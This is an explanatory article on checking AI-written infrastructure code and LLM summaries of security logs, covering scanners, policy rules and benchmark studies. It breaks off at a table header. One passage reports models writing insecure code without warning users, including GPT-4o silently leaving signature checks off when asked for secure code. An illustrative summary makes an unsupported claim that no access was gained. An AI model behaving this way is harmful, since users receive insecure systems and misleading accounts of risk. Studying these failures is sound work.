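# Checking AI-generated infrastructure code and security-log summaries

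## Configuration code, security logs and the terms used to check them

Infrastructure code consists of text files that describe the servers, networks, storage and permissions an organisation wants from a cloud provider. A tool reads the files and creates or changes those resources to match. Terraform, which HashiCorp released in 2014, is one such tool; CloudFormation, Kubernetes and Ansible have their own file formats. Language models can now write these files from a plain-English request. They also summarise security logs, the records of what happened on an organisation's systems, for analysts who would otherwise read the records themselves. Somebody has to check both the code and the summaries. The same incident often involves both, because a badly written firewall rule can cause the alerts that a model later summarises.

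### From text to live resource

Terraform files declare resources in blocks, and Terraform turns the blocks into calls to the cloud provider's programming interface, as Verdet, Hamdaqa and colleagues (2023) describe in *Exploring Security Practices in Infrastructure as Code*. A resource is one item, such as a storage bucket, a firewall rule or an access role. This fragment declares two of them on Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business:

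```
resource "aws_s3_bucket" "reports" {
  bucket = "example-quarterly-reports"
}

resource "aws_vpc_security_group_ingress_rule" "ssh" {
  security_group_id = "sg-0a1b2c3d4e5f67890"
  cidr_ipv4         = "0.0.0.0/0"
  from_port         = 22
  to_port           = 22
  ip_protocol       = "tcp"
}
```

The first block defines a bucket, a container for files in Amazon's S3 storage service. The second adds a rule to a security group, which acts as a virtual firewall for the servers attached to it. The rule allows incoming traffic on port 22, the usual port for SSH, the protocol administrators use to log in to Linux servers remotely. The value `0.0.0.0/0` means every IPv4 address. If the owner wanted to log in from only one office, the correct line would contain that office's address range and look almost the same.

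The first step is validation. According to HashiCorp's *terraform validate command*, it checks whether the files are syntactically valid and internally consistent, including attribute names and value types, without contacting remote services. Validation catches a misspelt `cidr_ipv4` but accepts the open address range because the range is well formed.

The plan comes next and lists what Terraform would create, change or destroy. Terraform reads the current state of whatever already exists, compares it with the files and proposes changes without carrying them out, according to HashiCorp's *terraform plan command*. For the fragment, the plan would list two resources to add and show `0.0.0.0/0` among the details without a warning. If a colleague changes the same system between the review and the apply, the effect may differ from what the reviewer saw, so HashiCorp advises re-checking the final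 plan before applying it.

The apply step makes the changes. When run interactively, it creates a new plan and asks for approval. The `-auto-approve` option skips that prompt. Applying a saved plan file also skips it, because Terraform treats passing the file as approval, according to HashiCorp's *terraform apply command*. HashiCorp suggests using saved plans in automated pipelines, where a person's last chance to object may come well before the changes are made.

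After that there is no further check. When someone adds a rule to a security group, the change reaches the attached servers automatically, according to AWS's *Configure security group rules*. AWS also warns that opening port 22 to `0.0.0.0/0` lets anyone reach the servers from any address. The server still needs a public route, and an intruder still needs a password, a key or a flaw to get in. Checks belong before the apply because a wrong line creates an exposure as soon as the apply finishes.

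The bucket looks as unprotected as the firewall rule, but it is not public. AWS (2023) announced in April of that year that all new buckets would block public access by default. AWS's *ACCT.08*, a page of account security advice, notes that a bucket policy can still grant access to the general public. Buckets created before 28 April 2023 may also lack the block. The effect of the same three lines therefore depends on a default that is not in the file.

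A scanner is a program, such as Checkov, Trivy or KICS, that tests infrastructure code against fixed security rules without running it. Each violation it reports is a finding. A scanner with a rule against SSH access from anywhere will flag the second block. A finding does not prove that there is an exploitable weakness, because a scanner that requires an explicit public-access setting will also flag the bucket, which is not exposed.

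The opposite failure, in which a scanner misses a real problem, is worse for the checker. If the address range is changed to `10.0.0.0/8`, a rule that looks for `0.0.0.0/0` no longer fires, but the new range still covers about 16.8 million private addresses. If the owner meant to admit one maintenance machine, and the company's whole internal network uses that range, every laptop on that network can now try the server's login port. This is an example of insecure logic, which is valid configuration that may pass every scanner but grants access or exposes something its owner did not intend. Nobody can recognise it from the file alone, because the checker also has to know what the owner wanted.

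People made these mistakes long before models did. Verdet and colleagues use a security group open to all sources as an example of a neglected practice. But when they ran Checkov on 812 open-source GitHub projects, they found that access restrictions were the most widely adopted category of good practice and encryption of stored data was the most neglected.

### From log events to a decision

Once the server is live, its network traffic leaves records. The lines below follow the format in AWS's *Flow log record examples*, with invented values:

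```
2 123456789010 eni-1235b8ca123456789 203.0.113.12 172.31.16.21 20641 22 6 20 4249 1790000000 1790000060 ACCEPT OK
2 123456789010 eni-1235b8ca123456789 203.0.113.12 172.31.16.21 20655 22 6 22 4391 1790000060 1790000120 ACCEPT OK
2 123456789010 eni-1235b8ca123456789 - - - - - - - 1790000120 1790000180 - SKIPDATA
```

Each line lists the format version, the account, the network interface, the source and destination addresses, the source and destination ports, the protocol (6 is TCP), the number of packets and bytes, the start and end times in seconds, and whether the firewall rules allowed the traffic, in that order. In the first two lines, a machine at 203.0.113.12 reaches port 22 of the server. `ACCEPT` means only that the firewall rules allowed the traffic, not that anyone logged in. The third line marks a minute for which AWS could not capture the data. A single skipped record can represent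 several missing flows.

Nobody watches such lines scroll past. A detection rule looks for a pattern in them and raises an alert. AWS's *Process flow log records in CloudWatch Logs* gives a simple one, an alarm that goes off after ten or more rejected attempts on port 22 within an hour. That alarm would stay silent here, because the open firewall rule causes the attempts to be accepted. GuardDuty, AWS's threat-detection service, also works from flow logs and has an alert for password guessing over SSH, `UnauthorizedAccess:EC2/SSHBruteForce`. (AWS calls these alerts "findings" too, in AWS's *GuardDuty finding types*; they have nothing to do with a scanner's findings.)

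Imagine a few hundred more lines like the first two, enough to set off the GuardDuty alert. A model with the alert and the flow log in front of it might write this log summary:

> Server 172.31.16.21 was the target of SSH password guessing from 203.0.113.12 between 14:13 and 14:16 UTC. The attacker did not gain access. Severity: low. Recommended action: restrict port 22 to trusted addresses.

The reader of a log summary is an analyst in a security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches an organisation's logs and alerts and decides what to investigate. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (Habibzadeh, Fevzi and Ebrahimi Atani, 2025) describes the usual division of labour. Tier 1 analysts, who are often junior, triage alerts by judging whether each one is genuine and how serious it is, then setting it aside or escalating it. Tier 2 investigates in depth and carries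 out repairs. Tier 3 handles major incidents and hunts for threats that no alert has caught, and tier 4 manages the centre. A four-sentence summary is appealing because alert volumes are high and tier 1 work is monotonous.

With this one, a tier 1 analyst would probably send a ticket to whoever owns the firewall rule and close the alert. Whether that is right depends on the server's role, which the model could easily get backwards. If the server is the target of the guessing, AWS rates the alert low and advises restricting the SSH port. If the server is doing the guessing, AWS rates the alert high and advises assuming that someone has compromised it, unless it has a legitimate reason to contact the other address. A summary that swaps the two roles could lead the analyst to handle an emergency as a routine ticket.

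The second sentence in the example is the weakest because flow records contain no logins, so the model had no basis for writing that the attacker failed or succeeded. AWS tells analysts with this alert to copy the source address, search for it in the server's own login log, and then check whether the security group is unrestricted. A supported claim is a statement in a summary that a checker can trace to specific events in the log. A checker can do this here for the two addresses. An omission is an event that matters to the verdict but is missing from the summary. The skipped minute could reasonably count as one, since the summary covers 14:13 to 14:16 as if the record were complete.

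Other logs also have limits. CloudTrail, AWS's record of actions taken in an account, would show when someone opened the port; LevelBlue, a security company, lists that event as `AuthorizeSecurityGroupIngress`. But according to AWS's *Understanding CloudTrail events*, CloudTrail files are not in chronological order and by default leave out data events, such as reading a file in a bucket. If a model finds no such reads and writes "no files were accessed", the log may not have been set up to record them.

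### What a checker can test each output against

Code has a fixed form, so a scanner can test it against rules. The test takes seconds, requires no knowledge of the organisation, and gives the same result each time it is run on the same file. However, the scanner can only detect what its rules cover. Verdet and colleagues observe that not every compliance guideline translates into a recognisable code pattern, and the owner's intention usually doesn't either.

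A log summary has no such rulebook. It can be fluent and well organised but still false, and the only way to tell is to compare it with the log. A program can do part of this, such as checking whether an address or time in the summary appears in the log. Deciding whether an event missing from the summary would have changed the verdict is much harder to automate.

A security-log summary exists because nobody had time to read the log, and checking it fully takes the time it was meant to save. People also tend to accept an automated account even when other evidence points to a different conclusion (automation bias). A bad firewall rule stays in the file, where next month's scan may find it, but a bad summary leads to a closed alert that nobody has a reason to reopen.

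### Analytic drift

"Analytic drift" is a working label, not an established term, for a change in an automated analysis's conclusions that the evidence does not explain. It is different from a single error in a summary, and it has three forms.

- **Along a chain of summaries.** An hourly note mentions possible password guessing. The shift report, written from the notes, drops "possible". The weekly report, written from the shift reports, has an attack. No new event came in at any point.
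- **Between runs.** The same model receives the same log and the same instructions twice, and rates the alert low the first time and high the second.
- **Over time.** Traffic that the system rated low in June comes back as medium in September, perhaps because the provider replaced the model or a colleague edited the instructions.

If the login log arrives and shows a successful login, the verdict should change, and under the condition about evidence that change is not drift. A verdict that is wrong in the same way every day is a stable error rather than drift.

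Published work uses several names for these things. The abstract of *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (Vinay, 2025) lists multi-step reasoning drift, latent inconsistency and version drift, but none of the fifteen failure modes in the body is called version drift. Other writers call variation between runs non-determinism. Because the names overlap, it is safer to check whether a study varied the number of summarising steps, the run, or the date and model version. HashiCorp's documentation uses an unrelated term, "configuration drift", to mean that live resources no longer match their code.

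### Precision, recall and kappa

Studies of checkers mostly report three numbers.

Precision is the share of flagged items that are real errors. If a scanner reports 20 findings and 15 are real errors, its precision is 15/20, or 0.75. When precision is low, people waste work on false alarms and eventually stop reading the findings.

Recall, also called the catch rate, is the share of real errors that the checker finds. If the same files contain 30 real problems and the scanner found 15, its recall is 15/30, or 0.5. A checker that flagged every line would have perfect recall but be useless, so neither number means much without the other. Recall is harder to measure, because somebody has to know about the 15 problems the scanner missed. Researchers solve this by planting errors themselves or by having experts decide the correct answers first.

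Cohen's kappa measures how far two judges agree beyond what chance would produce. With $p_o$ for the observed agreement and $p_e$ for the agreement expected by chance,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

so that 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Say an analyst and a model each sort 100 alerts into benign and malicious. Both call 85 benign, both call 5 malicious, and they split on the other 10, five each way. They agree on 90 of 100, so $p_o$ is 0.90. But each of them called 90 alerts benign and 10 malicious, so chance alone would give $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$. Kappa is then 0.08/0.18, or about 0.44, which is a good deal less impressive than 90%. A model that answered "benign" every single time would also have agreed with this analyst on 90 alerts, and its kappa would be zero.

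## What goes wrong in configuration written by a model

Most of the errors in model-written infrastructure code are ones people make too. Models open ports too widely, grant roles too many permissions and leave out encryption, and the code around the mistake usually looks competent. They also use settings that no cloud provider offers and tend to add resources that nobody requested.

### The errors, with examples

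The SSH rule in the earlier Terraform fragment was an open network rule. Here is another, from a database server's security group:

```
ingress {
  description = "Postgres from application servers"
  from_port   = 5432
  to_port     = 5432
  protocol    = "tcp"
  cidr_blocks = ["0.0.0.0/0"]
}
```

The description mentions only the application servers, so a reviewer who skims it will probably miss the open address range.

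An over-broad role gives a person or program more permissions than the job needs. Suppose a program has to read files from one bucket:

```
resource "aws_iam_role_policy" "report_reader" {
  role = aws_iam_role.reports.id
  policy = jsonencode({
    Version = "2012-10-17"
    Statement = [{
      Effect   = "Allow"
      Action   = "s3:*"
      Resource = "*"
    }]
  })
}
```

In an access policy, the action `s3:*` allows every S3 action, including deletion, and the resource `*` extends that permission to every bucket in the account. A narrower policy would allow only `s3:GetObject` on the one bucket the program needs. The program works under either policy, so running it will not reveal the excess permissions.

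Missing encryption is harder to spot because the file contains no wrong line. Chauhan (2026), in *IaC-Guard-V*, gives the example of a launch configuration, a template from which AWS starts new servers. A minimal version looks like this:

```
resource "aws_launch_configuration" "web" {
  image_id      = "ami-0a1b2c3d4e5f67890"
  instance_type = "t2.micro"
}
```

Checkov flags a server definition that lacks a `root_block_device` block with `encrypted = true`, the setting that encrypts the server's main disk. Missing logging is a similar omission. A bucket without access logging works normally, but if someone later needs to know who read a file, there is no record for an analyst or a model to summarise.

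A hard-coded secret is a password or key written into the file itself. Li, Grella and colleagues (2025), in *GENSIAC*, illustrate it with a database password of 1234 in an Ansible file. A similar task would be:

```
- name: Create the reporting user
  mysql_user:
    name: reports
    password: "1234"
```

Anyone who can read a configuration file can read a password written in it, and editing the file later doesn't remove the password from the repository's history. Li and colleagues point out that fixing many weaknesses of this sort requires information from the user. For example, the fix may depend on where the organisation keeps its passwords, and a model doesn't have that information unless someone provides it.

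Outdated syntax comes from changes in the provider, the plug-in through which Terraform reaches a particular cloud. Each provider version has its own list of valid resources and arguments (an argument is a single setting, such as `from_port` above). This block reserves a fixed public address in the old style:

```
resource "aws_eip" "office" {
  vpc = true
}
```

Newer versions of the AWS provider use `domain = "vpc"` instead. A model that learned from older code may keep writing the first form.

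The last example starts from a request for one storage bucket:

```
resource "aws_s3_bucket" "reports" {
  bucket = "example-quarterly-reports"
}

resource "aws_iam_user" "uploader" {
  name = "reports-uploader"
}

resource "aws_iam_access_key" "uploader" {
  user = aws_iam_user.uploader.name
}
```

The bucket works without the user account and its access key, and somebody now has to protect a long-lived credential that nobody requested. Extra resources are not always mistakes, though. In Terraform, the settings that block public access to a bucket are a separate resource, so a careful answer to a request for one bucket may well contain two or three resources.

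### Invented settings are more common than outdated ones

Outdated syntax was a minor source of errors in the one detailed count, even though a model's training stops at a fixed date. In *IaC Generation with LLMs*, Nekrasov, Fossati and colleagues (2025) ran GPT-4o on the 458 Terraform tasks of IaC-Eval, a public benchmark of plain-English requests for AWS infrastructure, and sorted the errors by hand. Terraform rejected 288 of the scripts (62.9%). Only 124 (27.1%) both passed Terraform's checks and matched the request.

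In 94.5% of the 774 technical errors, the code did not match the provider's list of valid resources and arguments. The most common error, with 326 cases, was an argument that the resource does not accept. Nekrasov and colleagues searched the AWS provider's change log for each of these arguments and found that 17 (5.2%) had once been valid. They classed the other 309 as invented, along with 102 of the 104 unsupported blocks and all 44 unsupported resource types.

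The split between invented and outdated elements is probably less lopsided than it looks. The search rule counted an element as outdated only if a change-log entry described it as deprecated, so an argument whose removal was described in other words would count as invented. The timing also favoured the model, because version 5 of the AWS provider came out in May 2023, before GPT-4o's training cutoff of October 2023, and was still the current major version during the study. A model whose training ended before a major release would presumably use more outdated elements.

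If a model invents an argument, Terraform rejects it before changing anything in the cloud, so the mistake wastes time but doesn't itself weaken security. But if the rejected line was meant to turn on encryption, someone who deletes it to clear the error also removes the intended protection.

Deprecated resources keep working during a warning period, and Terraform accepts them until the maintainers remove them. Nekrasov and colleagues classified 42 errors in scripts that passed Terraform's checks but did not fit the request, and 10 of those errors involved deprecated resources. A script can also pass those checks and be insecure, so *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform* (Vargas, Mansilha and Kreutz, 2026) treats validity and security as separate questions.

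### How often people make the same mistakes

Any figure for model errors needs to be compared with one for human errors. Verdet and colleagues scanned 812 GitHub projects with Checkov before most model-written Terraform existed, and broke down the results by category and cloud provider. The table gives the percentage of checks that passed.

| Category | AWS | Azure | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
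| No administrator rights by default | 98.9 | 32.3 | 98.8 |
| No hard-coded secrets | 98.6 | 100 | no rules |
| Restricted IP addresses | 88.2 | 70.6 | 62.3 |
| Restricted access policies | 82.6 | 78.7 | 72.4 |
| Encryption in transit | 63.1 | 63.3 | 3.5 |
| Encryption of stored data | 25.9 | 11.7 | 13.8 |
| Logging and monitoring | 15.4 | 16.2 | 50.9 |
| No outdated features | 10.3 | 36.3 | 44.2 |
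| All checks | 76.5 | 58.7 | 64.1 |

On AWS, people were better at limiting the permissions they granted than at turning on protections. They hardly ever gave out administrator rights, but they left most logging and encryption settings at the default. In 437 of 440 checks, they had not restricted the default security group of a private network.

According to Verdet and colleagues, Google applies most encryption practices by default, whether or not the file mentions them, so Google Cloud's 3.5% for encryption in transit is less alarming than it looks. Of the 57 failures for hard-coded secrets on AWS, only 17 were actual passwords or keys.

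Studies that count files or repositories instead of checks produce very different numbers. Li and colleagues cite two earlier surveys in which 10.4% to 40.1% and 17.9% to 32.9% of scripts contained at least one security weakness, depending on the project or tool. *TerraProbe* (2026) cites another that found administrator rights by default in 84.5% of Terraform repositories. This seems inconsistent with the 98.9% pass rate in the table, partly because one bad line is enough to count a whole repository as affected. That doesn't explain the whole difference, because the 113 failed AWS checks behind the pass rate could have affected at most 113 of the 401 AWS projects, or 28%. The survey must also have used a different sample or a broader rule. A model's rate is comparable with a human rate only if both use the same rules and the same unit of counting.

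### GenIaC-SecBench

*Compared to What?* (Shaw, 2026) presents GenIaC-SecBench, an August 2026 benchmark that runs model-written and human-written configuration files through the same scanners with the same settings.

It has 100 scenarios, each a plain-English request for infrastructure. Sixty are simple requests for a single service, and forty describe larger systems with networks, identities and databases. The twelve model configurations cover nine models: Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from Anthropic, GPT-5 and GPT-4o from OpenAI, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.7 Flash from Google, and the open models Llama 3, Mistral and Phi-3. Claude Opus 4.6 appears three times and GPT-5 twice, with different reasoning settings. Each model received each scenario once and was told to write production-ready code, but was given no general instruction about security.

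The models produced 1,196 usable files. Shaw discarded four others that were cut off at the model's maximum length. Checkov, Trivy and KICS scanned all 1,196 and reported 38,803 findings. The same three tools also scanned 634 human-written files from public repositories.

Networking was the largest named category, with 4,554 findings, followed by identity and access (2,849), logging and monitoring (2,149) and encryption (2,140). The remaining 27,111 fell into "Other", mostly because Checkov's rules do not closely match the categories.

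### Density, and why file size matters

A file with fifty resources gives a scanner more to flag than a file with two. Shaw therefore divides the findings by the resources and calls the result vulnerability density:

$$\text{density} = \frac{\text{findings from Checkov, Trivy and KICS together}}{\text{resources declared in the file}}$$

Two scanners that flag the same open port add two findings, so a density of 4 does not mean four separate problems per resource.

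Dividing the number of findings by the number of resources does not make files of different sizes comparable. Suppose a person writes a file with one storage bucket, and the scanners report 4 findings. The density is 4/1, or 4.0. A model writes the same bucket with the same 4 weaknesses, but adds three resources that no scanner rule covers. The density is now 4/4, or 1.0, so the model's file appears four times as safe even though it has the same weaknesses.

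Density also falls with size in the human files, from an average of 4.51 findings per resource in files with one resource to 1.10 in files with twenty or more. The human files average 5.31 resources, while the models' answers to complex scenarios average about 50. A comparison that ignores size would therefore favor the models. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, had a median density of 0.49 on complex scenarios, compared with 1.00 for the human files.

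Shaw instead sorted the files into groups by number of resources and compared models with people inside each group.

| Resources in the file | Model density relative to human density |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 times |
| 2 | 2.4 times |
| 3 to 5 | 2.3 times |
| 6 to 10 | 1.8 times |
| 11 to 20 | 2.3 times |
| 20 or more | 1.4 times (not significant, p = 0.058) |

After Shaw combined the groups, every configuration had between 3.21 and 3.87 times the human density. That is a narrow range for models that differ so much in size and age, though Phi-3 wrote so little readable code that its result means little. Shaw concludes that switching to another vendor's model is unlikely to solve the problem.

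Letting the model reason for longer helped slightly. On the simple scenarios, density was 13.2% lower when Claude Opus 4.6 used extended thinking, a mode in which the model works through a problem before answering (p = 0.012). Prompting the model to think step by step lowered density by only 1.3%, which could be chance. High reasoning effort in GPT-5 lowered it by 10.2%, which could also be chance. On the complex scenarios, none of the differences was statistically significant.

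Even the 13.2% is uncertain, because extended thinking required a higher randomness setting (a temperature of 1.0 instead of 0.2), and the difference was no longer statistically significant after Shaw corrected for testing all 66 pairs of configurations. The model also did little reasoning in this mode. For a simple scenario, it used a median of 29 tokens (word fragments) on reasoning, and the median answer was 886 tokens long. For a complex one, the medians were 151 and 18,533. The results therefore don't show how well a model would do if it reasoned at length about its configuration.

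### How much of the result holds up

One problem is that a benchmark measures whether the model follows instructions if its prompts request an insecure server and its scoring counts the insecurity as an error. Shaw classified 52 of the 100 scenarios as requests for an insecure state, such as a server with a public address and an open SSH port. Another 33 requested a protective state, such as a private bucket, and only 15 described a function and left security to the model.

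The first version of Shaw's paper described the prompts as purely functional. Chauhan, who had no part in the work, audited the released files and found that most of the prompts were not. He classified 49 of the 100 scenarios as insecure, 41 as protective and 10 as functional, and agreed with Shaw's classification on 75. They differed mainly over complex prompts that asked for security in one place and openness in another. The table shows how each classification affects the ratio of model to human density.

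| Type of prompt | Shaw's classification | Chauhan's classification |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for an insecure state | 3.72 times | 3.73 times |
| Asks for a protective state | 2.39 times | 3.38 times |
| Describes only a function | 4.01 times | 2.50 times |
| All prompts | 3.50 times | 3.50 times |

Without the insecure prompts, scanners still flag every configuration more often than the human baseline, by 2.40 to 3.87 times on Shaw's classification and 2.48 to 4.21 times on Chauhan's. Only the functional prompts would show what a model does by default, and for those the figures are 4.01 on Shaw's classification and 2.50 on Chauhan's. That group has at most 149 files across twelve configurations, and Shaw accepts that it is too small to settle the question.

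The human baseline has weaknesses too. All 634 files come from three public repositories, and nobody wrote them in answer to the 100 scenarios. Many are curated examples, which may be tidier than a company's real code or may leave out logging and backups to keep the lesson short. Shaw does not claim to know which way this biases the comparison. Human rates vary widely between surveys, so the choice of repositories could plausibly change the ratio a good deal.

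A less obvious weakness is that the combined ratio of 3.50 depends on the 4.9 for files with a single resource, since the ratio in every other size group is below 3.50. If the combined figure is a weighted average of the six groups' ratios, single-resource files must carry at least 44% of the weight. Also, 4.9 times the human figure of 4.51 would be about 22 findings on a single resource, which is a lot even with three scanners.

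The resource counter may be partly responsible. Shaw warns that it undercounts resources in the models' CloudFormation and Kubernetes files, which makes the densities for those files too high. It counted an average of only 0.90 resources per CloudFormation file. If it counted one resource in a file that had five, that file would be placed in the one-resource group with the findings from all five. The pooled comparison covers 999 files. At most 956 of them can be in Terraform or Azure's own format, so at least 43 are CloudFormation or Kubernetes files, for which the count is faulty.

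Kubernetes files also produce more findings in general. In Checkov's own test suite, Chauhan counted about 24 violations per Kubernetes directory and about 4 per Terraform directory. A group with many small Kubernetes files would therefore have poor results whoever wrote the files.

Shaw argues that reviewers neglect short snippets, where the relative risk is greatest. Reviewers may well do so, but the evidence that short snippets are so much worse comes from the least reliable group in the study. A large file also has more findings in total, even at a lower density, which matters when a team decides how to spend its review time.

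Not every finding is something an attacker can exploit. *Compared to What?* comes with a public dataset, *GenIaC SecBench*, which lists the rules that each file broke. One Claude Opus 4.6 file has a network rule that opens remote desktop access to everyone, which is serious. The same file also has findings because a bucket lacks event notifications, a copy in another region, and a time limit for abandoned uploads. Those are matters of cost and housekeeping, and an attacker gains nothing from them. Six more findings in the file are for unrestricted default security groups, the setting that people left alone in 437 of 440 checks.

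Trivy and KICS rated 4,503 of their 24,786 findings (18%) as high or critical severity. Checkov gives severity ratings only with a paid subscription. The ratio between models and people is based on all findings, whatever their severity, so it could be larger or smaller for the serious ones alone.

The models' files still had roughly twice as many findings per resource as the human files. Among files with between two and twenty resources, the ratio was 1.8 to 2.4, and the gap does not depend on the insecure prompts. In Terraform, the most reliable format, the models' files averaged 4.60 findings per resource against 2.75 for the human ones, even though the models' files were on average ten times as large, which should have lowered their figure. The more precise ratio of "3.21 to 3.87 times" is less reliable. It is specific to these models, these 634 files and three sets of scanner rules, so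 a team that wants to know its own ratio would have to scan its older files alongside the new ones.

### Requests that invite insecure code

People ask for insecure things, often without realising it, so a model's response to such requests is worth testing separately. Firouzi, Bhatt and Ghafari (2026), in *Can Developers rely on LLMs for Secure IaC Development?*, tested two models that are now old, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They collected insecure Ansible and Puppet files from GitHub, identified 89 distinct patterns in them and wrote a scenario around each. A scenario might ask for passwords protected with SHA1, an obsolete algorithm, without mentioning that it is weak.

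Both models produced secure code in only 7% of the scenarios. Every scenario pushed towards an insecure answer, so this result is close to a worst case and doesn't show how often ordinary requests go wrong.

When a model follows a risky instruction, explaining the risk gives the user a chance to reconsider. GPT-4o wrote insecure code without a warning in 75% of the scenarios and with one in 17%. Gemini wrote it without a warning in 56% and with one in 37%. Gemini's code was no safer, but its answers included a warning about twice as often.

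Adding the word "secure" to the request raised GPT-4o's share of secure answers to only 17% and Gemini's to only 8%, according to the abstract. The body of the paper gives a maximum of 19%. GPT-4o still wrote insecure code without a warning in 44% of cases, and Gemini in 34%.

In one test, Firouzi and colleagues gave GPT-4o an existing Ansible file that downloaded software over an unencrypted connection with signature checks switched off, and asked for new, secure code to start two services. GPT-4o left the signature checks off and did not mention them. Much everyday work with infrastructure code is similar, since teams mostly extend existing files.

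### More resources, more findings

Terraform accepts code from newer models more often, but scanners still flag a great deal of it. In *Evaluating Security Policy Compliance in Infrastructure as Code* (2026), Hase, Wang and colleagues at Mitsubishi Electric and its research laboratories tested eleven models from 2024 and 2025 on the same 458 IaC-Eval requests that Nekrasov and colleagues used. If a script failed validation, the model received the error messages and tried again, up to five attempts in total. Checkov then scanned the results with its default rules.

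Some recent models reached validation rates of 80% to 90%, even on the harder tasks. Checkov typically reported five to fifteen violations per script, depending on the difficulty of the request. The table gives the totals for the five OpenAI models, oldest first.

| Model (version date) | Info | Low | Medium | High | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (August 2024) | 552 | 1,653 | 503 | 348 | 3,056 |
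| GPT-4.1-mini (April 2025) | 528 | 1,727 | 490 | 258 | 3,003 |
| o4-mini (April 2025) | 523 | 1,790 | 504 | 226 | 3,043 |
| GPT-5-mini (August 2025) | 661 | 2,329 | 592 | 343 | 3,925 |
| GPT-5.1-codex-mini (November 2025) | 613 | 2,050 | 524 | 253 | 3,440 |

Hase and colleagues attribute the larger totals to larger scripts. Models that declared more types of object also had more violations. IaC-Eval supplies a reference script for each request, so they also checked how much of the models' output had a counterpart in the reference. Some older models, including GPT-4o-mini, did better on this measure than newer ones, because the newer models included more objects that the reference lacked.

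The comparison with IaC-Eval's reference scripts is better evidence of over-generation than GenIaC-SecBench provides, because the scripts answer the same requests as the models. In GenIaC-SecBench, most of Shaw's configurations averaged between 13 and 36 resources per file, against 5.31 for people, but the people were answering different requests. Each reference script is still only one possible answer, and the comparison cannot distinguish pointless additions from useful ones, such as a separate encryption setting.

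The totals also don't show how severe the violations were. GPT-5-mini had 28% more violations than GPT-4o-mini, but about the same number of high-severity ones. GPT-5.1-codex-mini had 13% more in total but 27% fewer high-severity ones. Nearly all of the increase was in violations graded informational or low. A team that tracks only the total would conclude that its newer model was less safe, even though serious violations had held steady or fallen.

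A low total can also be misleading. CodeLlama, a small open model from Meta, had the fewest violations of the eleven models, with 2,227. But Checkov cannot read scripts with parsing errors, and Hase and colleagues left those scripts out of the count, so a model can have a lower total because more of its scripts are broken.

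## Running validators and security scanners

Teams usually check infrastructure code with the fastest, most general tests first and rules specific to their organisation last. For Terraform, the order is formatting, validation, plan, security scan and policy rules.

| Check | What it reads | What it can find | What it cannot find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format | The text of each file | Untidy layout, and syntax too broken to read | A wrong value in a tidy file |
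| Validation | The files and the provider's list of valid settings | Invented settings, references to missing resources, resources that depend on each other in a circle | A valid setting that is insecure |
| Plan | The files, their input values and the existing infrastructure | Missing inputs, unexpected changes and deletions | Whether anyone wants the changes |
| Scanner | The files or the plan | Violations of its built-in rules | Anything its rules do not cover |
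| Policy rules | Usually the plan | Violations of the organisation's own decisions | Decisions that nobody has written as a rule |

The format check, `terraform fmt -check`, is useful because a model often rewrites a whole file to change one line, and a consistent layout makes that line easier to find. The check has almost nothing to do with security.

Because the list of valid settings changes between provider versions, the version number belongs in the record of every validation result.

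Making a Terraform plan requires access to the cloud account, and a Terraform file can use the `external` data source to run a program on the machine that makes the plan. It is safer to scan model-generated files first and then make the plan with read-only credentials.

A scanner can read the plan as well as the files. The README of Checkov shows how, with commands like these:

```
terraform plan -out=review.tfplan
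terraform show -json review.tfplan > review.json
checkov -f review.json
```

The second command converts the plan to JSON, a text format that other programs can read. Some misconfigurations are visible only at this stage, according to a course page from FAUN.dev. Suppose the SSH rule contains `cidr_ipv4 = var.admin_range`, and a separate file sets that variable to `0.0.0.0/0`. A scanner that reads only the first file finds only the variable's name, while the plan contains the address range itself. The plan still lacks some values, which don't exist until the apply. The JSON file can also contain passwords in plain text, so it needs the same protection as any other secret.

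### A policy rule, line by line

A scanner's built-in rules are the same for every customer. An organisation's own decisions need their own rules, for example that administrators may log in only from the office network, 198.51.100.0/24. This rule is written in Rego, the language of Open Policy Agent, a general-purpose rule engine:

```
package terraform.ssh
import rego.v1

deny contains msg if {
  some rc in input.resource_changes
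  rc.type == "aws_vpc_security_group_ingress_rule"
  rule := rc.change.after
  rule.from_port <= 22
  rule.to_port >= 22
  rule.cidr_ipv4 != "198.51.100.0/24"
  msg := sprintf("%v opens port 22 to %v", [rc.address, rule.cidr_ipv4])
}
```

The rule checks every change in the plan and produces a message for any change that meets all the conditions. The SSH resource from the first Terraform fragment meets them all because its type matches, its port range starts and ends at 22, which satisfies both port conditions, and its address range, `0.0.0.0/0`, differs from the office network. The rule therefore produces a message, and the pipeline stops.

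If someone changes the range to `10.0.0.0/8`, a built-in rule that looks for `0.0.0.0/0` no longer flags the resource, but this rule still does. If the range is `198.51.100.0/24`, the last condition is false and the resource passes.

The rule also gives wrong results in some cases. A security group rule that admits all protocols has no port numbers, so the comparison with 22 fails and the resource passes, even though port 22 is open. The database example in the previous section puts its `ingress` block inside an `aws_security_group`, a resource type this rule doesn't check. An address range that is determined only during the apply is missing from the plan, so that resource also passes. The rule wrongly rejects `198.51.100.7/32`, a single machine in the office, because it compares text instead of checking whether one range lies inside the other.

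A policy rule therefore needs its own tests, with files that must fail and files that must pass. This extra work is one reason to use a scanner's own format for custom rules where possible. *Shifting Cloud Security Left*, by christophetd, compares Terraform scanners but leaves out Open Policy Agent because it takes more effort to use, though it can test any JSON file, including a Terraform plan.

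### Seven models and two scanners

*Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform* (August 2026) is the most useful study of how model-written code performs at each step, because it reports validation, plan and scanner results for the same files. It covers three closed models (Claude Opus 4, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) and four smaller open ones, all as they stood in May 2026.

Vargas and colleagues took 17 scenarios from IaC-Eval, all concerning storage buckets, encryption keys or private networks. They gave each model six versions of every scenario, five times each, which produced 510 files per model and 3,570 in total.

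The six versions combined two prompt styles with three levels of security instruction. Only one style included a secure example file. The first level did not mention security. The second gave general instructions to use encryption and secure connections and to block public access. The third listed specific Checkov and Trivy rules and the settings they require, which gave the models the test criteria in advance.

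The scanners checked only the files that passed validation. The table shows their results at the third level for scenarios where the model produced at least one valid file at every level.

| Model | Passed validation | Valid files that also passed the plan | Passed Checkov, third level | Passed Trivy, third level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
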